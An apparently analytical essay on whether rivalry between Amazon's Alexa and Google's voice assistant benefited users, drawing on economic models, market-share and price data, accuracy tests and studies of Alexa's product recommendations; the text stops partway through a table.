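# Did competition between Amazon's and Google's voice assistants serve users?

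## How voice assistants make money and when competition helps users

A voice assistant is software that turns a spoken request into an answer or an action. Amazon makes Alexa, Apple makes Siri, and Google made Google Assistant before it began moving users to a newer assistant, Gemini. Much of their use is on smart speakers, which are internet-connected loudspeakers with microphones. Amazon announced the first commercial smart speaker, the Echo, in November 2014. Google followed with Home in 2016 and Apple with the HomePod in 2018.

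Amazon runs an online store, and Google runs a search engine and sells advertising. Neither company makes most of its money from speakers, but both businesses can gain from what people say at home. Competition could therefore push them to build what users want, but also to fill homes with cheap devices that serve the store and the advertising business. Apple competes for the same customers but earns most of its money from selling devices, which makes it a useful comparison.

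### One request, from the kitchen to the server and back

An Amazon speaker's microphones pick up sound continuously, and a small program on the device checks it for the wake word. When someone says "Alexa, order AA batteries," the program detects "Alexa" and the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. A similar sound from a television can also trigger the speaker. Such a false wake can send Amazon conversation that nobody meant to share.

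On the servers, one program turns the audio into text. Another identifies the request (here, to buy AA batteries) and picks a service to handle it. In generative assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, a large language model does much of this second step. Amazon's own store handles the battery order. An outside supplier might provide a weather forecast, and a skill, an application another company has made for Alexa, might handle a pizza order. A speech synthesizer then turns the service's text result into audio, and the speaker plays a reply naming a product and its price.

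After the exchange, Amazon can keep the recording, the transcript and a log of what Alexa did, all attached to the household's account, and the store keeps the order. The maker of a skill receives the content of requests sent to that skill and can keep its own records. Employees or contractors may also listen to a sample of recordings to correct the software's mistakes, a practice called human review. How long the data is kept depends partly on the default settings, which apply unless the user changes them.

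The battery order also shows how a voice assistant can make money. Amazon has already sold the speaker, at a profit or a loss. It earns a retail margin on the batteries, or a fee if another merchant sells them, and it may earn more if the batteries are one of its own brands. A seller might pay Amazon to suggest its batteries, which is advertising. The household may subscribe to Prime, Amazon's membership program, and the speaker can lead it to a paid music service. Amazon can also use the recording to help train speech recognition, and the purchase to make suggestions elsewhere in its store.

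Google gains less directly from a speaker because a spoken answer has no page of results on which to sell advertisements. The speaker keeps people in the habit of asking Google, and the company may learn something about their interests. Apple can use Siri mostly as a reason for people to buy another Apple device. These incentives show who would profit from using a recording for a particular purpose, but they don't prove that any company does so.

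### Four questions about users' interests

"Serving users" is too vague to test. Four narrower questions can be answered with evidence:

- Is the product cheap and good? Price records, reviews and error rates bear on this.
- Are its recommendations the ones users would pick if they were informed? A researcher can show people the alternatives, with prices and ratings, and see what they choose.
- Does the company handle data as users expect? This takes two measurements, one of what people believe and one of what actually happens.
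- Can users leave? The answer is a sum: new speakers, hours spent setting up again, and light bulbs or locks that stop responding.

Users may benefit from low prices but be worse off in other ways, and the two can be connected. A company may sell a speaker cheaply because it expects to earn money from users' data or from steering their purchases. Whether users still gain overall depends on how much they save compared with how much these practices harm them.

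### Why rivalry should help, and how a hidden attribute defeats it

The standard argument for competition is that two firms selling similar speakers will try to take each other's customers by charging a little less or offering a little more. They keep doing so until the price is close to cost. The argument still holds when firms also earn income after the sale. A firm that expects $30 from each buyer later can afford to sell $30 below cost, and more or less has to if its rival does, so the buyer gets the $30 up front as a discount.

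This assumes that buyers compare everything that matters to them. A hidden attribute is a feature they do not see or weigh when they choose. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would expose such features, since a rival could win customers by offering a fairer deal and telling people about it. In 2006, Gabaix and Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* why a rival may choose not to do this.

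Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. The guest also spends $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which she doesn't consider when she books and which, for simplicity, are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent then charges $100, includes the extras for free and warns the public about Hilton's. A guest who understands the warning still books at Hilton, but she avoids the extras by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi instead of renting a car. Her total is $90, made up of the $80 room and $10 worth of inconvenience. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because Transparent's warning helps Hilton's customers save money but doesn't persuade them to switch.

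The general condition is simple. Let α be the share of buyers who overlook the extra, p̄ the most a firm can charge for it, and e the effort of avoiding it. Firms can go on hiding the price, even if advertising is free, when

α > e / p̄.

Unaware buyers fund a discount of αp̄ on the main product, and an informed buyer stays with the firm that hides the extra's price as long as this discount exceeds the effort e. At Hilton everyone starts out unaware, so α is 1, which is greater than e/p̄ = 10/20, and the price stays hidden. The main product sells for its cost minus αp̄, plus a margin μ that shrinks to zero as competition becomes perfect. Industry profit depends only on μ, whether or not firms hide the extra's price. Thin profits, or losses like those later reported for Alexa, therefore don't show that users got a fair deal.

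Suppose a speaker costs $50 to make and brings in $30 later through a practice that buyers do not notice, such as steering orders toward the maker's own brand or using recordings in a way that people did not expect. Competition would cut the price to $20. How good a deal that is for the user depends on how much the practice harms them.

| Speaker | Price in the shop | Later harm to the user | Real cost |
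|---|---|---|---|
| With the practice, mild harm | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| With the practice, severe harm | $20 | $45 | $65 |
| Rival without the practice | $50 | $0 | $50 |

In the mild case, the user ends up $20 better off than she would with an honestly priced $50 speaker, and banning the practice would make her worse off. In the severe case, she loses $15. The rival looks worse in both cases because the shopper sees $20 on one box and $50 on the other.

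Whether the rival could win buyers by explaining the difference depends largely on whether users can switch the practice off. Suppose they can, but the setting is deep in a menu and finding it takes $5 worth of trouble. An informed buyer can then buy the cheap speaker and change the setting for a total of $25, counting the trouble. If one buyer in five does this, the practice earns an average of $24 per speaker instead of $30, and the price rises to $26, still far below the rival's $50. The rival's speaker becomes the better buy for informed people only when fewer than one buyer in six remains unaware of the practice. An opt-out that few people use can therefore shield a bad practice from competition, even as it protects the people who find it.

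Without such a setting, the rival has a better chance of winning buyers. A buyer who believes its warning compares $65 with $50 and switches. Gabaix and Laibson note that firms will also hide charges that nobody can avoid, as long as some buyers are unaware of them. But in their model such a charge only moves money from buyer to seller, so an honest firm has no waste to eliminate. In the severe case here, $15 of the harm benefits nobody, so a rival could attract buyers by eliminating that waste if it could prove its claim. Proving it is hard because users can't see what happens to a recording on a server.

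Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to learn about hidden attributes from experience, and they think consumer magazines help speed this up. They also expect firms to keep inventing new attributes to hide.

### What changes after the purchase

Learning the truth a month later is of limited help, because the user cannot recover the $20. From then on, staying with the harmful speaker costs her $45 and moving to the honest one costs $50, so it is reasonable for her to stay. Her switching cost is what she would lose in money, time or working devices by moving, and it grows with every bulb, lock and thermostat she connects.

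*Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes how firms whose customers find it hard to switch must choose between a low price, which wins market share, and a high price, which profits from customers who are already locked in. A company can do both by starting with a low price and raising it later. A smart speaker company could also profit from locked-in customers without raising its price, by showing more advertising, loosening its data policy or removing a free feature.

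Economists disagree about how bad this is. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that firms compete in advance for the power that lock-in gives them, through introductory offers and price wars, and that this competition can adequately replace ordinary competition or even be fiercer. Cabral derives conditions under which switching costs make a market more competitive, including that the costs are low and that firms care a great deal about future profits. Switching costs may be low for a household with one small speaker but probably aren't for one with thirty connected devices, although common technical standards reduce them by letting devices from different brands work together.

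The hopeful version also requires buyers to roughly foresee the second stage, so that they can demand a large enough discount at the start. People who bought a speaker in 2016 had no good way to guess what its maker would do with it ten years later.

### Advice from a company with something to sell

An assistant that responds to "order AA batteries" is also giving advice, and worries about that advice date from 2016, the year Google entered the market. That August, Stucke and Ezrachi (2016) asked in *Is Your Digital Assistant Devious?* whether assistants could limit competition and move wealth from users to the companies behind them. In October, the two law professors described how this could happen in *The Rise of the Machines* (2016), on Oxford Law Blogs. They argued that people who rely on a "digital butler" stop comparing prices and reading independent reviews, and so become less aware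 of their other options. Meanwhile, the company learns their habits, their weak moments and roughly the most they would pay. It can then promote its affiliates' products, make rivals harder to reach, and present this as personalization.

Stucke and Ezrachi did not expect the market to correct this. They predicted that more users would bring more data, which would strengthen the leading platforms and make it harder for newcomers to enter. In their longer 2017 article, *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy*, they added that assistants would probably escape the notice of antitrust authorities. They made these forecasts before there was much behavior to study, and they assumed that people would let a smart speaker do their shopping, but the forecasts were specific enough to check.

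Voice makes the concern sharper because it narrows the choice. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a search on a computer, which returns a ranked list of products, with a spoken query to a smart speaker. Owens (2022), writing about deceptive design in voice interfaces, notes that a screen can present far more information at once than a spoken reply. A customer who hears only one suggestion cannot notice, as they could with a list, that the third product is cheaper.

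A company that wants repeat business can still profit from recommending something bad, as Peitz and Sobolev (2025) show in *Inflated Recommendations* for a firm without competitors. Some of the firm's customers are picky, because the product is worth a lot to them if it suits them and little if it doesn't. Others are flexible and value it at a middling amount either way. Suppose the product costs $75 to supply and is worth $110 to a picky customer whom it suits, $30 to one whom it doesn't, and $90 to a flexible one. The firm would like to charge everyone $90, so it recommends the product to every picky customer whom it suits and to one in three of those whom it doesn't. The product is then worth $90 on average to the picky customers who are recommended it. Customers know the policy and still follow the advice, and some of them pay $90 for a product worth $30 to them. In the model, the firm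 gains from this only when picky customers are a small enough share of the market.

How competition between sellers affects users depends on what the sellers compete over. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) study two sellers and an adviser that belongs to one of them. They name the assistants of Amazon, Google and Apple as a market where the problem may grow. The adviser sends some customers to its own seller even though the other would suit them better. If the sellers compete on price, the favored seller charges more because it gets these customers anyway, so the advice steers more people toward a worse deal and users always lose. If the sellers compete on quality, as free services funded by advertising do, the extra customers give the favored seller more reason to invest in improving its product. Users can then gain overall, provided that improving quality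 costs little enough and the two products are close substitutes.

Battery sellers seem to compete on price, while map and video services seem to compete more on quality. In the model, telling users about the adviser's bias limits that bias when sellers compete on price but has no effect when they compete on quality. Requiring the adviser to recommend each of the two sellers half the time leaves users worse off in both cases, because each seller is then guaranteed customers and has less reason to cut prices or improve quality.

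An adviser can also be independent and take commissions from competing sellers. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) model this for financial products and health services in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, they find that competition through commissions can add efficiency, and that banning commissions or requiring disclosure can backfire when advisers care about their reputation. Where reputation does not matter, disclosure is good policy. The case for requiring disclosure from voice assistants therefore depends heavily on whether bad advice damages their reputation. A customer who receives working batteries will seldom find out that better ones were available for less.

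Several competing advisers would not necessarily solve this either. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) model a user whose software agent collects recommendations from many platforms, each of which can exaggerate how well its product fits. The user learns the truth only about the product she consumes. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit, so the claims carry no information and the user is effectively picking at random. Recording each platform's credibility helps, but it takes time, because each added platform needs checking and the user makes no more purchases than before. Suppose she leaves a platform worth 0.5 to her for a market of eight that includes it, one platform worth 1 and six worth nothing. All eight claim a perfect fit. After four purchases her average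 is at most 0.375, so she would have done better to stay with her original platform.

In simulations based on Amazon data, Zheng and colleagues found that credibility records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform. Users benefited in a simpler artificial market. A household with one speaker is in a worse position than users in either simulation, because it usually gets one company's suggestion and has no other to compare it with.

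### Separating the effect of competition from everything else

These theories describe what competition could do, but they are not evidence that it caused any particular price cut or privacy setting after 2016. Such changes can also result from cheaper chips, embarrassing news stories, regulatory inquiries, or companies' own reasons for improving their products.

One way to isolate the effect of competition is to compare what a company does before and after a rival's move. If Amazon had held a price steady for a year and cut it within weeks of a Google launch, rivalry would be the likely reason. The case would be stronger if Google's speaker had reached some countries later than others and Amazon had cut its price only where Google's was already on sale, since cheaper components would have lowered costs everywhere. The timing can still mislead, because companies often hear about a rival's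 product in advance and respond before it appears, and most speakers get cheaper around the holidays anyway.

Comparing Amazon and Google with Apple is another way to test whether their sources of income explain how they treat users. When the same scandal or new rule affects all three in the same month, they face similar pressure but make money differently. If Apple drops a practice that the others keep, Amazon's store and Google's advertising business become plausible explanations for keeping it. If all three behave alike, those businesses explain less than their critics suppose. With only three companies, one episode proves little. Apple also charges more and advertises itself on privacy, so its customers may want different things.

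Gabaix and Laibson's work most directly suggests comparing features within a single company to see which improved. Their condition applies to each attribute separately, so one product can have both transparent and opaque attributes. If they are right, competition should improve the price, sound and speed of answers, which shoppers notice, much more than the storage of recordings or the reasons behind product suggestions. Comparing features within the same company over the same years also removes the differences that complicate the Apple comparison.

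Gabaix and Laibson suggest ways to tell which features count as hidden. One is to ask people at the point of purchase. In a survey they cite, only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Another is to check whether a company has made important facts harder to find than trivial ones. On Hewlett-Packard's website, printing costs were more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about it. A third is to look for a main product sold below cost alongside expensive extras, though they warn that this is not enough on its own.

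Sometimes a reporter or a court filing reveals a practice that users didn't know about. If the company then changes the practice after leaving it alone for years, users' ignorance was probably part of why it lasted. But fear of regulators could also lead the company to change it. Competition is the better explanation if rivals start to advertise that they do things differently, or if customers start to leave.

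## 2014–2018: The race to put speakers in homes

Amazon first sold the Echo by invitation in November 2014, for about $200, and opened sales to all Americans in mid-2015. The Echo had few rivals until November 4, 2016, when Google released Home at $129. Apple planned to release the HomePod before the end of 2017 but missed the holiday shopping season and released it in February 2018, at $349.

### Market shares, and why the counts differ

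Amazon was still far ahead six months after Google entered the market. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Amazon had about 70% of the US market and Google 23.8%, as reported in *Amazon Is Dominating the Voice-Assisted Speaker Market* (Rao, 2017).

Three firms tracked the smart speaker market over the next two years, and they disagree about how far Google caught up. eMarketer estimates how many people use each brand, and Fox Business' *Amazon Is Losing Its Grip on the Smart Speaker Market* reports its later figures. Voicebot, a trade publication, surveyed American adults for its *Smart Speaker Consumer Adoption Report* (2019). Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP) surveys speaker owners every quarter, and its *Smart Speaker Market Shows Continued Growth* (2019) includes figures up to the middle of 2019.

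| Firm and date | Amazon | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMarketer, 2017 | 70.6% | 23.8% | 5.6% |
| eMarketer, forecast for 2019 | 63.3% | 31% | 12% |
| Voicebot, January 2018 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Voicebot, January 2019 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| CIRP, June 2018 | 70% | 24% | 6% (Apple only) |
| CIRP, December 2018 | 70% | 24% | 6% (Apple only) |
| CIRP, June 2019 | 70% | 25% | 5% (Apple only) |

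Voicebot estimates that Amazon's share fell 11 points in a year, while CIRP estimates that it didn't fall. CIRP leaves out brands such as Sonos, as *CIRP Reports that U.S. Smart Speaker Installed Base Rose to 66 Million* (2019) points out, but that doesn't explain the gap. Without the smaller brands, Amazon's share in Voicebot's figures still falls from about 80% to 72%. Chance may explain more. Voicebot surveyed 1,038 adults, according to *U.S. Smart Speaker Ownership Rises 40% in 2018 to 66.4 Million* (2019), and about 270 of them owned a speaker, so its estimates of share could easily be off by 5 or 6 points. CIRP's estimates, based on 500 owners, could be off by about 4.

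eMarketer's shares add up to 100 in 2017 and to 106 in 2019, apparently because a person with two brands now counts for both. That inflates the later figures, so Amazon's decline on this measure was probably a bit steeper than it looks.

Worldwide shipment figures are less reliable. For the first quarter of 2018, the research firm Canalys put Google ahead for the first time, with 3.2 million speakers to Amazon's 2.5 million, while Strategy Analytics put Amazon ahead, with 4.0 million to Google's 2.4 million. Their totals for all makers were close, at 9.0 and 9.2 million. Shipments also differ from sales to consumers, as VentureBeat (2018) cautioned, since a shipped speaker may still be in a shop's stockroom. Google's shipments were still clearly growing fast. Strategy Analytics estimated that they rose from 0.3 million in the first quarter of 2017 to 2.4 million a year later.

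By CIRP's estimate, the number of speakers in US homes nearly doubled during 2018, from 36 million to 66 million, so many buyers were choosing their first speaker and could pick either brand without giving anything up. But the share of speaker households with more than one device also rose that year, from 18% to 35%, which made switching brands harder. Mike Levin, a co-founder of CIRP, thought both companies were deliberately encouraging people to put speakers in several rooms.

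### The price cuts and the cost of parts

Amazon had a cheap speaker long before Google did. It introduced the Echo Dot in March 2016, two months before Google announced Home, and released a cheaper version that autumn. *Amazon Echo Dot Teardown*, by the market research firm ABI Research, treated it as an open question whether Google would follow Amazon below $50. Google did in October 2017, with the $49 Home Mini. Reports that Google was working on a speaker had appeared by March 2016, so Amazon may have expected a rival when it introduced the Dot, but it can't have been reacting to a product already on sale.

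The price war started a few weeks after the Mini's release. Amazon cut the prices of all six Echo devices for Black Friday, and the Dot went from $50 to $30. Google cut the Mini from $49 to $29 and the full-size Home from $129 to $79, according to RetailWire's *Amazon and Google engage in a smart speaker price war*. Google also gave free Minis to people who bought its Pixel 2 phone. Fox News' *Amazon Echo prices turn smart-speaker market on its ear* said Amazon had forced Google to offer the discounts. By then the new version of the full-size Echo cost $100, about half the 2014 price.

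Fortune's *Amazon Echo vs. Google Home* (2018), a Reuters report, gives ABI's estimates of what the parts cost, which allow a rough check of whether the companies sold below cost.

| | Usual price | Holiday price | Estimated parts | Holiday price minus parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $50 | $29–30 | $31 | −$1 to −$2 |
| Home Mini | $49 | $29 | $26 | +$3 |

If ABI's estimate is right, Amazon lost money on each Dot it sold at the sale price, which didn't cover the parts. The Mini's price did cover its parts, leaving $3 for shipping, overhead and other costs. Google also sold the Mini through Walmart, Target and Best Buy, which presumably kept some of the $29. Google therefore probably lost a little on each Mini too. The analysts Reuters spoke to thought both companies had lost a few dollars per speaker or broken even.

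ABI examined the Dot before the Mini existed, and parts often get cheaper as production grows, so the Dot's parts may have cost Amazon less than $31 by the holidays. The holiday prices were also sale prices. At the usual price, the Dot brought in $19 more than its parts cost and the Mini $23 more, which may or may not have covered the other costs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the companies sold speakers slightly below cost during a holiday sale, but it shows little about the rest of the year. Selling below cost makes sense for firms that count on earning more from each buyer later, and antitrust authorities eventually took an interest in the practice.

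Cheaper parts can't explain a temporary discount of 40% that arrives in one week, but ordinary holiday discounting might. The two small speakers ended up within a dollar of each other, and both companies cut prices to the cost of the parts or near it, which points to rivalry. American prices alone can't show whether rivalry or the holidays caused the discounts. Prices abroad would make a better test, since Amazon sold the Echo without competition from Google in Britain from September 2016 to April 2017, and in Germany from October 2016 to August 2017.

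Apple wanted to profit from the HomePod itself and to sell more Apple Music subscriptions, at $9.99 a month. One HomePod cost as much as twelve discounted Minis. It was a much better loudspeaker, so the comparison is loose, but the price gap fits the companies' different sources of income. Paul Erickson, an analyst at IHS Markit, called the discounts "great for consumers and bad for Apple." Even so, Reisinger (2018) reported in *Apple's HomePod Is Starting to Capture More Smart Speaker Market Share* that the HomePod had 6% of the US market within months of its release.

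### The fight over YouTube and Amazon's shelves

In 2017, Amazon refused to sell Google's smart speaker, the Google Home, or Chromecast, Google's device for playing video on a television. It also kept Prime Video, its own video service, off Chromecast. In November 2017, it stopped selling some new products from Nest, Google's sister company for thermostats and cameras. When eWEEK asked about these decisions, Amazon's spokesman did not explain them.

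Google could retaliate by withholding YouTube. In September 2017 it removed YouTube from the Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a touchscreen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Feuding with Amazon, Google pulls YouTube from Fire TV and Echo Show* (2017), Google said at the time that Amazon's version of YouTube broke the terms of service and worked badly. YouTube returned in November, according to Multichannel News' *YouTube to Drop Access on Amazon FireTV, Echo Show Devices* (2017), but on December 5 Google announced that it would withdraw the service again, this time from Amazon's Fire TV streaming devices as well.

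Google now gave a different reason. In a statement that Fortune (2017) printed, it complained of a "lack of reciprocity" and listed the products that Amazon wouldn't sell and the video service it wouldn't share. *Google blocks YouTube on Amazon devices in escalating feud* (Liedtke, 2017) called the move retaliation and described consumers as caught in the crossfire. Amazon replied that Google was setting "a disappointing precedent" and that its own devices would send people to the ordinary YouTube website (Gruber, 2017). The block was in force by January 2, 2018, when Android Authority's *Google blocks YouTube from Amazon's Echo Show and Fire TV devices* (2018) found that the YouTube app on both devices only opened the website.

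Amazon and Google did not settle their dispute until April 18, 2019, when they jointly announced that the official YouTube app would come to Fire TV, and Prime Video to Chromecast and televisions running Google's Android TV (Amazon, 2019). De Vynck (2019) described this as a further thaw in a frosty relationship. Neowin reported that the apps arrived three months later, about a year and a half after the block began. The settlement covered video on televisions and did not help shoppers who wanted to compare an Echo with a Google Home in Amazon's store.

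The people who lost most were those who already owned an Amazon device. They had paid for something that played YouTube properly, and then had to put up with a web page or buy another device, such as a Roku or Google's Chromecast. The press covered the problem at length and every affected owner could see it on the screen, but that didn't end it quickly, because an owner's only real threat was to throw away a working device. Competition made matters worse, since each company controlled something that the other's customers wanted and could withhold it to hurt its rival.

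Being both a shop and a manufacturer also put Amazon at a disadvantage. Canalys thought Google's biggest advantage was that other retailers and phone companies preferred to promote its speakers, because Amazon competed with them. Where people bought a speaker therefore had some influence on whether they were shown Amazon's or Google's.

### How well the assistants answered

Loup Ventures, a technology investment firm, ran the most useful series of tests. It asked each speaker 800 questions in five categories: local businesses, shopping, navigation, general information, and commands such as setting a reminder. It recorded whether the speaker understood the words and whether it gave the right answer or carried out the command. The firm first ran the tests in February 2017, three months after Google Home went on sale, and repeated them in August and December 2017 and December 2018. Loup Ventures'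 *Faceoff* covers the August round, MediaPost gives detailed scores for December 2017, and Loup Ventures' *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test* covers December 2018.

| Test | Alexa understood | Alexa correct | Google understood | Google correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 94% | 34% | 77% | 39% |
| August 2017 | 96% | 54% | 95% | 65% |
| December 2017 | 98% | 64% | 100% | 81% |
| December 2018 | 99% | 73% | 100% | 88% |

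These are large gains for less than two years, but some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. Amazon's app displayed what the Echo heard, but Google's gave no transcript, so the testers had to guess from Google Home's replies whether it had understood. That may explain part of Google Home's jump from 77% to 95% in six months. Loup also changed the questions in December 2017, adding some about smart lights and plugs, and kept adjusting them in 2018. The August test used an Echo Show instead of an ordinary Echo. Loup's disclaimers also state that the firm invests in this kind of technology.

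Much of the early improvement came from adding missing features. In February 2017, both speakers said they couldn't help with more than 90% of the navigation questions. By August, Google Home answered 92% of them correctly and the Echo Show 63%. If navigation made up about a fifth of the questions, improvement on them accounts for more than half of Alexa's overall gain over those six months.

*Google Home Outsmarts Amazon Alexa in 3,000 Question Quiz* (Pullen, 2017) reports that the advertising agency 360i put 3,000 questions to both speakers in June 2017 and found Google Home six times as likely to answer correctly. Loup Ventures found a gap of 5 points in February and 12 in August. Both firms' tests put Google ahead, but the size of the lead means little because it depends heavily on the questions chosen. Most owners wouldn't have noticed the lead if they mainly used their speakers for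 music and the weather. Loup cited figures showing that 74% of owners played music on their speakers and that 65% of Alexa users had never enabled a skill.

The marketing firm Perficient ran a second series of tests, using about 5,000 questions each year, all of them factual. Its *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2018* (2018) separates how often an assistant tries to answer from how often its attempts are completely right. Alexa tried to answer 19.8% of the questions in 2017 and 53.0% in 2018. Its accuracy on those attempts fell slightly, which is unsurprising for an assistant taking on harder questions. The report discloses that Perficient had built software for both Alexa and Google Assistant.

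Perficient also found that nearly all the wrong answers were obviously wrong. An assistant asked to compare a tiger and a cheetah might give an irrelevant answer, but it wouldn't mislead the user with a plausible falsehood. Owners can therefore judge the quality of factual answers for themselves, and competition ought to work best on qualities they can judge.

Loup's shopping questions revealed a different kind of error. In December 2018, the testers asked how much a manicure would cost. Google Assistant gave typical salon prices, starting at about $20, while Alexa offered to sell them an electric manicure kit for $59. Alexa's answer was wrong, but it is what one would expect from an assistant that treats questions as searches of Amazon's store. Google had taken the lead in this category a year earlier, answering 72% of questions correctly to Alexa's 42%, helped by partnerships with Walmart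 and Target.

### Did Google's arrival make Alexa better?

Both series started after Google had entered the market, so there is no score for Alexa from 2015 or 2016. Without one, we can't tell directly whether Alexa began to improve faster once it had a serious rival. The next best approach is to look at assistants that were less involved in the race.

Speech recognition was getting better across the industry. By December 2018 every speaker Loup tested understood at least 99% of the questions, even the Invoke, a Harman Kardon speaker with Microsoft's Cortana that hardly anyone bought, so Amazon and Google can't credit their rivalry for that improvement. But Alexa's progress in these tests came mostly from getting better at answering the questions it understood. It already understood 94% of them in February 2017 and gained only 5 points after that, while its share of correct answers rose by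 nearly 40 points.

Other companies' assistants also got better at answering questions. On the iPhone, where Siri wasn't competing with smart speakers, it went from 66% correct in 2017 to 78.5% in July 2018, according to 9to5Mac. Loup Ventures had tested Siri on and off since 2012, well before the first Echo, and saw improvement over that whole period. Among smart speakers, Amazon and Google led the race but improved no faster overall than the stragglers during 2018. Alexa gained 9 points, while Google Home and Cortana on the Invoke each gained 7. Siri on the HomePod gained 22 points in nine months, which Loup attributed to Apple enabling more kinds of request.

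The evidence from the year before looks better for competition. Alexa gained 29 points between February and December 2017. Siri on the iPhone gained 9 in eight months, a much slower pace, though Loup called it "more or less in line" with the speakers. Perficient also found that Alexa improved more, attempting 33 percentage points more of the questions in 2018 than in 2017, while Siri and Cortana each attempted roughly 10 more. However, Alexa also started furthest behind, and a young product with obvious gaps can improve quickly without competition. I expect competition sped up Amazon's work, but these numbers can't show by how much.

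Progress then slowed. Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019* (2019) found that every assistant tested the year before had become somewhat less accurate, and suggested that existing methods had reached their limits. Amazon and Google were competing as hard as ever in 2019, so if competition had determined how fast the assistants improved, they should have kept improving.

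The rivalry shows most clearly in the features the companies copied from each other. In February 2017 Google Home could handle a follow-up question and Alexa couldn't, but by the end of 2018 Loup found Alexa much better at them. Google Home at first couldn't order products by voice, but by the end of the period it could do so about as well as an Echo. Google followed the Echo Dot with the Home Mini, and the Echo Show with its own smart display in October 2018. In spring 2017 both companies announced major upgrades within about a month, and as a result *Google Home vs. Amazon Echo, round 2* (2017) had to revise a comparison that was only weeks old.

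Better answers don't seem to have won Google many of Amazon's customers, however. Google led in all of Loup's tests, by as much as 17 points, while Amazon kept between 60% and 70% of the American market. A company that loses few sales by giving worse answers has less reason to improve them than the standard argument for competition assumes. Buyers did respond to price. The Dot became the best-selling product on Amazon's site when it dropped to $30. Cheap speakers are the easiest of users' gains in these years to credit to the rivalry.

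## From 2017: Shopping by voice and the single recommendation

Selling a speaker for about the cost of its parts makes sense for a retailer if the owner then shops by voice. Some analysts expected voice shopping on a large scale. *Dreaming of an Amazon Christmas?* (Cheris, Rigby and Tager, 2017), a holiday newsletter from the consultancy Bain, cited a forecast by RBC Capital Markets that households would have 128 million Echo devices by 2020 and that customers would spend an average of $400 through them.

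When Dash and colleagues asked an Echo Dot in India to buy a hiking backpack, Alexa named one product, an AmazonBasics model for 2,824 rupees. It explained that the backpack was "Amazon's Choice" and put it in the shopping cart. Saying "order it now" would have completed the purchase.

The customer could still open the cart on a phone and look for something better, but people tend to keep a default, partly because they take it as a recommendation. The reason given for the default can make it more persuasive. In a survey by Dash and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they were likely or very likely to buy a product that Alexa introduced as Amazon's Choice, and the same share said this of "a top result."

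The claims that an assistant favored its owner and that its suggestions left customers worse off need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other. How much they matter depends on how many people bought things by voice.

### How many people bought by voice

In August 2018, the technology news site The Information reported that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year, and that 90% of those who tried it did not try again. The figures came from two people familiar with Amazon's internal numbers, according to TechRadar's *Do you use Amazon Alexa to buy stuff?* (2018). Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reports that Amazon disagreed with the figures but offered no others. Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa speakers by then, so 2% would be about a million buyers, of whom about 100,000 would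 have tried again.

Surveys gave much higher numbers. Voicebot found in 2018 that 26% of smart speaker owners shopped by voice, and in December 2018 eMarketer forecast that 27% would in 2019. Chain Store Age (2019), a retail trade magazine, treated 20% as an acceptable estimate.

Differences in what people counted might explain the tenfold gap, which is too large to be sampling error. Someone who ordered batteries once in 2017 could call herself a voice shopper in a survey without appearing in Amazon's figures for 2018. Some respondents may also have counted checking a price or adding milk to a list as shopping. The figures are compatible if many owners tried voice shopping and few made a habit of it, which the 90% figure also suggests.

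Quartz cites a 2017 survey in which American Alexa owners spent $1,700 a year at Amazon, compared with $1,300 for Prime members and about $1,000 for customers without Prime. This doesn't show that owning an Echo made them spend more, because Amazon's keenest customers were probably also the most likely to buy one.

Google had no comparable store of its own, so it offered other companies' goods. From February 2017, Google Home owners could order from Costco, Walgreens, Whole Foods and other retailers through the Google Express service, according to Coresight Research (2018). The French chain Carrefour partnered with Google in June 2018. By then Amazon and Google were competing for retailers as well as shoppers, according to RetailWire's *Report says voice commerce is all talk* (2018).

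Google had no battery brand of its own to promote, so its approach avoided one conflict of interest, although Google could still have favored some partners over others. The approach didn't make comparing prices much easier, because a household with one speaker still heard only one company's suggestion.

Stucke and Ezrachi warned in 2016 about people who let a "digital butler" do their shopping and stop comparing prices. Few households did this in 2018. Voice purchases may have become more common since then. Amazon reports that customers complete three times as many with Alexa+ as with the original Alexa, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026).

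### How good Alexa's suggestions were

Dash and colleagues, computer scientists in India and Germany, tested Alexa's suggestions on a larger scale. They expanded the 100 most popular search terms on Amazon to 1,000, using Amazon's autocomplete suggestions and the wording of product pages. A program turned each term into speech and asked an Echo Dot to buy the product. At the same moment, a browser searched for the same words on Amazon's Indian website, using the same account and delivery address. The researchers then looked for Alexa's choice among the search results, leaving out advertisements.

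Alexa described 662 of the 1,000 products as Amazon's Choice and 251 as "a top result." For the other 87 it gave reasons such as "the best selling option" or the customer's order history. Amazon says the Amazon's Choice label highlights highly rated, well-priced products that can ship immediately. The researchers asked 100 people what they understood by these phrases, then checked how often the products fitted the most common interpretation.

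| What Alexa or Amazon said | How respondents most often understood it | Products that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Choice: "highly rated" | Average rating of at least 4 out of 5 | 100% |
| Amazon's Choice: "well-priced" | Among the five cheapest on the first page | 23% |
| Amazon's Choice: place in the search results | Among the first five | 74% |
| "A top result" | The first result | 19% |

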